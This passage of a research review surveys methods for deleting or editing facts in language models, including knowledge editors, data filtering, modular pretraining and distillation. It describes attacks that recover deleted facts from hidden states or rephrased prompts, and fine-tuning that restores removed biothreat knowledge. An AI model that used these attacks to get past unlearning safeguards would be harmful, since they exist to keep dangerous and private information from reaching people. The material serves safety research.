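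The row labelled DPO is a useful comparison because that method also aims for a refusal. According to the paper's appendix, it trains the model on "I don't know" answers to the forget questions and on the original answers to the retain questions. AlphaEdit did much better with the same kind of target and no retain questions, so its advantage comes from how it writes the refusal.

A model can score low on overlap without refusing. When the researchers asked the AlphaEdit model who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the output was "204 years ago." They tried to fix this by having the model generate its own refusal for each question beforehand, following examples such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." This made both AlphaEdit and WISE more robust to rephrasing. Twenty volunteers also rated the answers. Their trustworthiness ratings in the 2026 AAAI version of the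 paper were about 2 out of 5 for AlphaEdit and about 3 for WISE.

The ranking also depends on the model. On Llama3.1-8B, AlphaEdit left an overlap of 0.52 on the forget set, so the model still produced much of the knowledge it was supposed to forget. On Mistral-7B, WISE scored 0.05 on the forget set but only 0.13 on the retain set, and gradient difference balanced forgetting and retention better than either editor.

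### Why ROME appears to forget everything

ROME's edits damaged the model so badly that it could hardly answer anything. Its forget score of 0.01 would otherwise be excellent, but its retain score was only 0.04. The same happened with MEMIT, although forty facts are few for that method.

Li and colleagues repaired both methods by merging questions. They joined several forget questions into one prompt and made a single edit with one refusal as the answer, so the weights changed fewer times. To compare the results, they used a combined score:

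score = 1 − overlap on the forget set + overlap on the retain set

A model scores about 1 if it has forgotten nothing or if it has collapsed. The original overlap was 0.82, so a perfect deletion would score about 1.8. With 80 separate questions, ROME scored 1.0. When the researchers merged the questions five at a time, leaving 16 edits, ROME's score rose to 1.62 and MEMIT's to 1.63. AlphaEdit scored 1.64 without merging, and gradient difference scored 1.60.

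The questions can be merged into one edit only because they all have the same new answer, a refusal. Inserting the Space Needle's new chief executive and its new roof would require two different answers, so deletion by refusal is easier than insertion in this respect. It is less clear how one edit affects five questions, since ROME writes under the key of a single subject.

### Weaker results on fine-tuned facts

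For facts learned in fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They trained Llama2-7B until it answered all of them correctly, then tried to delete 20 answers (the forget set). AlphaEdit reduced overlap to 0.05 on the forget set, but also to 0.25 on the other contracts. WISE kept overlap at 0.94 on the other contracts, but only reduced it to 0.68 on the forget set. Gradient difference did better than both, with 0.25 on the forget set and 0.80 on the other contracts.

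Li and colleagues suggest that models may hold pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editors were designed for the pretrained kind. AlphaEdit may have failed for a simpler reason. It protects only the keys represented in its sample of Wikipedia text, which can't include invented contracts. In a run with 40 deletions, overlap fell to 0.01 on the remaining contracts but was still 0.73 on the questions about world facts, which supports this explanation. The researchers acknowledge that gradient difference has an advantage because it trains on some of the contracts it is supposed to keep.

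### Recovering the answer with twenty guesses

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, had already used ROME and MEMIT to delete facts and then attacked the edited models. They edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using only facts the model knew, so that it gave an empty response. In their main runs this response was the word "dummy", which worked better than "I don't know".

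The attacker gets 20 guesses. Patil and colleagues justify this with three cases. In the first, the attacker can check guesses, as with a password. In the second, the attacker can act on several guesses at once, for example by harassing a person at every possible email address. In the third, a person has asked for their address to be deleted and would not be satisfied if it still turned up in a short list.

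Two of the attacks read the model's hidden states. They multiply the state at each layer by the matrix that normally turns the final state into token probabilities, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. One attack collects the most probable tokens at several layers. The other collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most from one layer to the next, since a deleted answer often appears in the middle layers and then vanishes. A third attack samples the model's answers to rephrased questions and needs no access to the weights.

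After deletion with ROME, the best attack on hidden states recovered 38% of the CounterFact answers, and rephrasing the prompt recovered 29%. After deletion with MEMIT, these two kinds of attack recovered 73% and 49%, and an attack on hidden states recovered 89% on zsRE. Even with a single guess, an attacker could recover 18% of the facts deleted with ROME.

These rates include some luck. When the answer is a country, for example, someone who listed 20 large countries would often name the right one without any help from the model. The low-budget result is harder to explain by luck.

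The choice of replacement also mattered, and its effect differed between datasets. When ROME wrote a false answer instead of "dummy", the hidden states revealed more than 99% of the CounterFact answers, but fewer of the zsRE answers than with "dummy".

Patil and colleagues then changed the edit's objective to make the predictions at intermediate layers as spread out as possible. With ROME, this cut the success of both attacks on hidden states to below 3%, but rephrasing still recovered 28% of the deleted facts on CounterFact. Adding rephrasings to the edit helped only when the attacker used exactly the same ones or when the edit was strong enough to damage many neighbouring facts. Patil and colleagues call deletion "tractable but difficult". On this evidence, it is difficult because a defence against one kind of attack does little to stop the others.

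### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that many edits fail because they change the wrong stage of recall. In their account, some MLP layers look up a fact and add it to the subject's hidden state. Later components extract the relevant part and put it into the form the prompt requires. Editing the extraction stage may stop one kind of prompt from retrieving the fact but leave it available to another.

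They tested this mainly with facts about which sport an athlete plays, on two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model and, separately, parts of it chosen by causal tracing.

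All the edits were trained on one form of prompt, but only edits to the lookup layers also worked well on multiple-choice questions. The model chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 points higher after these edits than after the others. Guo and colleagues also ran the relearning test on the athletes' true sports. Relearning recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still detect almost every athlete's true sport in the early layers after the edits guided by causal tracing.

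These edits insert a false sport rather than a refusal, which may explain the 20%. With only three sports to choose from, a model that had lost the fact would be right about a third of the time by chance. A lower rate suggests the model still held the false answer.

Guo and colleagues also tested unlearning without a replacement, which aims to lower the probability p of the true sport. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, which has no lower limit. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% lowers log p as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so training can push p far below the probability that a model that never learned the fact would assign. They instead used a loss based on log(1 − p), which barely changes once p is small. They report that unlearning was also more robust in the lookup layers, though most of their detailed evidence concerns editing.

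The results agree with the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but suggest that other ways of locating facts can help. They may also explain why Patil and colleagues could recover so much of the deleted information, since ROME edits only one MLP layer and the model may look up the same fact in several.

### Making a model forget a person

A privacy request often concerns all the information a model stores about a person. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) adapt MEMIT to remove such information. Their method (CAE) turns Wikidata facts about a person, such as Jackie Chan, into prompts and adds paraphrases. It then selects the prompts, usually a few dozen, whose keys best cover the variation in the set.

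For each prompt, it then searches for a change δ to the hidden state h that makes the model answer "Unknown". MEMIT would run each search independently. CAE adds a penalty that pulls each result towards the average of the earlier ones:

loss = −log P(Unknown | prompt, h + δ) + λ‖(h + δ) − average of earlier results‖²

The last step applies MEMIT's least-squares formula. The penalty suits deletion because every fact about the person should get the same answer, so it doesn't matter that the facts share nearly the same key.

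Han and colleagues deleted 100 people from Llama 3 8B, starting from the original model each time. These are the scores on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real-world knowledge:

| Method | All questions about the person | Adversarial questions | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.6 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 12.8 | 10.3 | 55.7 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
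| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 58.9 | 84.1 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 36.1 | 79.9 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 31.4 | 76.4 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 22.0 | 72.2 |

CAE removed more than the other editors but also lost more neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit removed little, much as in the test by Li and colleagues on Llama 3.1. After CAE, the model still gave the old answer to about 30% of reversed questions, down from 88%. Ordinary fact edits also tend not to carry over to reversed questions.

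The researchers also deleted information about five people, one after another, and stress that the earlier deletions lasted. But after they had deleted three people, including Bruce Lee and Jackie Chan, the score for a fourth, Warren, had fallen from 0.85 to 0.26, although they had not yet edited anything about Warren. Deleting many people's data this way might also delete information about people who never asked for it to be removed.

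### Returning nothing at all

In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) replace the refusal with the token that ends a text, so the model should output nothing. They also require the edited layer's new output to be perpendicular to its old one. Let the columns of M be the old outputs for the facts to forget. The method multiplies the layer's matrix W by another matrix on the left:

Ŵ = PDW, with MᵀP = 0

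P projects out the directions in M. D is fitted by least squares so that the forget keys lead to the new target and other keys keep their outputs as far as possible.

Because MᵀŴk = 0 for every key k, the layer can no longer write along the old directions for any question. AlphaEdit instead restricts the keys that an edit can affect. If the value for Pike Place Market also points partly in the old directions, it loses that part. Deleting a few facts removes only a few directions out of thousands, so Lin and colleagues recommend the formula for small requests.

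A vector can also be perpendicular to the old output and still contain the fact being deleted. Suppose the old output for the Space Needle is (1, 1), where the first coordinate stands for Seattle and the second for height. The vector (1, −1) is perpendicular to it but has the same Seattle coordinate.

For larger requests, Lin and colleagues use a version that adds a change to W, protects old keys as AlphaEdit does, and encourages the outputs to be perpendicular without requiring it. They used it to delete 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B. The average probability of the old answer fell from 22.1% to 0.0% on the original prompt and from 19.6% to 5.1% on paraphrases. With AlphaEdit, these probabilities ended at 1.4% and 10.2%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%, and to 15.7% with AlphaEdit. On zsRE, the new method lowered the probability of the old answer only from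 33.8% to 25.3%.

The low starting probabilities mean the model barely knew many of these facts, so the test is easier than the one by Patil and colleagues.

### Whether a refusal means ignorance

A model can output "I don't know" while still holding the fact. For this reason, Patil and colleagues object to training models to withhold dangerous information. A model that could describe how to make a bioweapon but refuses to still seems to have a problem. The objection applies most clearly to WISE, since anyone who has the weights can discard its side memory.

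Li and colleagues choose the refusal on the premise that a model that never saw the fact would say that it doesn't know. On this premise, a refusal is the correct behaviour rather than a disguise. This is a good answer to the complaint that refusals are arbitrary, but it concerns only the model's outputs, not what its weights still hold.

The claim is doubtful even for outputs alone in cases where a model that had never learned the fact would guess instead of refusing. Some of the example refusals in Li and colleagues' work also express something other than ignorance. In one, the model is "unable to provide an answer" about the top university in the UK, but nothing would lead a model that had never read about British universities to use that wording.

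The tests in these five papers mostly concern silence. This is what each of them tried:

| Paper | Rephrased questions | Multiple-choice or adversarial prompts | Search for the old answer in hidden states | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
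| Lin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

Han and colleagues also tested whether texts about a deleted person were still familiar to the model, and found that they had become harder for it to predict. Lin and colleagues plotted the edited layer's outputs and found that they had moved away from those before the edit. This confirms that the edit changed that layer, but it doesn't show that the answer is gone from the other layers.

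None of the five papers reports a comparison with a retrained model, which would test the reply directly. PISTOL would make this comparison easy to run. Li and colleagues could fine-tune a fresh copy of Llama2-7B on 380 of the 400 contract answers and ask it about the other 20. After training on so many definite answers about contracts, the model might well invent answers to those 20.

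## Defining every change by the training data it imitates

The retrained model usually serves as a standard for deletion, but it can define the other operations too. On this view, every change to a model's knowledge aims at the model that different training data would have produced. Let D be the original training data, R the texts to remove and A the texts to add. The changed weights θ′ should then satisfy

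distribution of θ′ = distribution of Train((D \ R) ∪ A)

where Train is the original training procedure, including its randomness. Only R and A differ between operations:

| Operation | Texts to remove (R) | Texts to add (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: the Space Needle's roof looks like a soccer ball | None | Reports about the painted roof |
| Update: the tower is in Paris | All texts that place it in Seattle | The same texts, rewritten to place it in Paris |
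| Deletion: the tower's location | All texts that give its location | None |
| Concept erasure: Seattle | All texts about the city | None |

This definition is the broadest candidate for a single framework, and it solves some earlier problems. A deletion request now has a target, which is whatever the retrained model would output, whether that is "Portland", a refusal or a lucky guess. Deletion also becomes the exact reverse of insertion, because adding new reports to D and then removing them gives back D. The definition avoids the recovery postulate, because adding one text back does not restore what the model learned from the other texts that were removed.

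Real updates often need no removal. Old articles that quote Ron Sevart as the tower's chief executive are still accurate for their date, so a developer only has to add news of the successor. A false update, such as the move to Paris, is much harder to make.

The definition fits topics better than the labels that LEACE erases, such as part of speech. Nobody could filter part of speech out of a training set, because every word has one.

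Adding texts to the training data is also much easier to imitate than removing them. A developer can continue training a finished model on new documents, as in synthetic document finetuning, but nobody knows how to continue training so that the model ends up as if it had never been trained on a given text. The most convincing results on removal come from researchers who controlled the model's training.

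### Filtering out biology before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed texts related to biological weapons before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in a main phase, then on 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. They flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of all documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier rechecked the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

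These are the percentages of correct answers. Guessing would give 25% on each test:

| Training data | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The middle column shows scores from a test in which the model never saw the four options together, and the researchers compared the probability it gave each answer. The filtered models scored close to chance, whereas a similar test had revealed surviving knowledge in 14 of the 23 unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined. The filtered models' higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect clues in the options, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models could answer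 from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model, and they resisted the fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. It failed even when the fine-tuning texts were ordinary Wikipedia articles.

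An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, therefore claims resistance to tampering rather than immunity to it.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards too much text when the fact to be removed often takes up only half a sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. To filter out medical content without discarding the text around it, they trained a classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, then hid the medical ones during training.

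The largest model trained with token filtering, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The effect of both filters grew with model size. Hiding tokens was also harder to reverse than RMU, because a model treated with RMU needed only a thirteenth as many tokens of medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model.

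These models also test the premise that a model that never learned a fact would say it doesn't know. After ordinary chat training, they answered health questions with irrelevant, repetitive or false text. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But after a little refusal training, the model with hidden tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and was not noticeably more likely to decline ordinary requests. Missing data therefore doesn't produce "I don't know" by itself, at least in models of this size, but it may help a model learn when to say it.

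### GRAM: knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted to give virologists a model that knows virology, and everyone else a model that doesn't, would have to train two. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get both from a single training run. AE Studio developed their method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), with Anthropic. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which lets the developer choose which parameters learn from which data.

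GRAM adds a small module to each MLP layer for every category of knowledge that a developer may want to remove. The layer's output is

output = core(h) + m₁·module₁(h) + m₂·module₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training treats the two kinds of text differently:

- On general text, the core is on and learns. Now and then a randomly chosen module is on as well, so that the core works with or without it.
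- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, but the rest of the model learns only some of the time.

Virology knowledge then accumulates mostly in its own module, which the developer can delete after training. The separation is deliberately incomplete, since the general weights also learned from about half the batches on dangerous topics in the main experiment. Letting them learn from more of these batches makes the model better at a topic but makes its knowledge of that topic harder to remove.

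Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, its ratio is 0.6. Much of the improvement on any kind of text comes from learning language in general, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge. The ratio is useful when compared with that of a model trained on filtered data.

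In a small test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics meant to be kept, and models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96. With one topic's module turned off, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for filtering. The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering on both what it kept and what it removed. It also resisted fine-tuning on the removed topics about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training.

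Comparing five configurations took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. The single GRAM run provides 16 configurations, because each of the four modules can be on or off.

GRAM did better than filtering when half the training texts had no labels, with a ratio on removed topics of 0.60 against 0.85. A filter has to treat unlabelled virology as general text, so the model learns it anyway. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM on unlabelled text with every module on, and they think that a module already specialized in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a forerunner of GRAM was also robust to wrong labels, though it required more computation. In the GRAM experiment, however, labels were missing at random, while a real classifier would probably miss the same unusual kinds of text repeatedly.

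The evidence is preliminary in other ways too. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, but trained each model of 2 billion or more only once. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can help with a task, and did not turn them into assistants. Their fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* used 600 times as many. LoRA adapters, small matrices trained on top of a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, though they combined less well and had no advantage when labels were missing. The gap to an ordinary model grew with size, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it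 ever will.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a finished model can become equivalent to a retrained one by copying its outputs. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English only to stand in for the retrained model. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

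Judged by outputs alone, this was a nearly perfect deletion of Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned the copy on Korean text, it relearned the language quickly. A new model with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean as slowly as the English-only model did. The definition therefore has to concern the weights, or at least how a model responds to further training, because matching outputs isn't enough.

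Developers can use this result without having a retrained model to copy. They apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs, a procedure known as distillation. The new model learns what the old one does but doesn't inherit the weights that still hold the knowledge. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

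θ(start) = (1 − α)·θ(unlearned) + αβ·noise

Here α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage slowed relearning but took more compute to repair. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

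Those results come from small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication. On Gemma-2-2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO also slowed relearning, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

One of them has since come to doubt that robust removal can take little work. On this view, a capability results from structure that supports many other abilities, not from a separate part of the network, so removing it takes roughly as much work as rebuilding that structure. Damaging the weights would be necessary but might not be enough. Deeb and Roger managed to remove random birthdays, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic for isolated facts learned in fine-tuning, but it fits most of the evidence on broad capabilities.

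### What the ideal model can still do

A model that matches the definition perfectly may still reveal a deleted fact, because it can infer the fact from others or read it in a prompt. A model that never read where the Space Needle stands could find out with one web search. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biothreat papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but when given it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts, but only until they were fine-tuned.

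Filtering may also be less effective in large models because they can infer some of what was removed. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, after removing cyber-related data from its training but keeping general coding data. It scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still outperformed its predecessor. Either the filter missed a lot or, as I think is more likely from these scores, much of hacking ability comes from being good at coding.

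The definition also works poorly for general tendencies, as opposed to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that another team had trained on text without toxic and harmful content. When the prompt included a few examples of compliance, the model complied with harmful requests more readily than its unfiltered counterpart, scoring 0.85 against 0.67. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which few documents contain, but not for behaviour that requires no special knowledge.

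### Choosing the texts

Insertion is difficult for a different reason, because synthetic document finetuning adds new texts without removing the old ones. Even a model that perfectly imitated the combined training set could still give the old answer, as did the model trained on documents that said to bake cakes at 450°F. Properly teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris would require finding every text that places it in Seattle and deciding how each would read if the tower were in Paris.

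O'Brien and colleagues combined removal and addition by filtering out the biothreat texts and mixing in false versions of biothreat papers. They expected the errors to make the models more resistant, but the errors brought no clear benefit and often raised the scores on biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the papers, falsified one at a time, did not form a coherent set of beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had avoided this problem by deriving all their documents from one description.

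The number of added texts matters too. A single press release about the painted roof might barely change a model, while 40,000 articles would probably make it mention soccer balls too often. As with deletion, the formula gives a definite target only after someone has chosen the texts.

### An ideal that comes too early and costs too much

Researchers can build the ideal model for comparison, but doing so is rarely feasible outside research. The training runs for *Deep Ignorance* were covered by a $476,000 contract, and the models were not meant to compete with others of their size. No company would retrain a leading model to check whether it had deleted one address. Even if one did, a single retrained model would not show the full range of acceptable results, because training is partly random.

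Researchers could make the comparison for real knowledge with less compute by using existing models. O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models, and EleutherAI suggests using them to compare unlearning with filtering. Researchers could apply RMU or a knowledge editor to the unfiltered model and check how closely it comes to resemble the filtered one, including how fast it relearns the removed knowledge.

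Timing is a harder limitation. Developers must decide what to filter, or which categories GRAM will use, before training. Distillation can wait until a model is finished, but it then takes much of the work of training another. Most requests to edit a model arrive after training and concern details nobody anticipated, such as a new chief executive or one person's address. In tests on children's stories, GRAM handled up to 20 topics, far fewer than it would need to have a module for every person who might ask a company to forget them.
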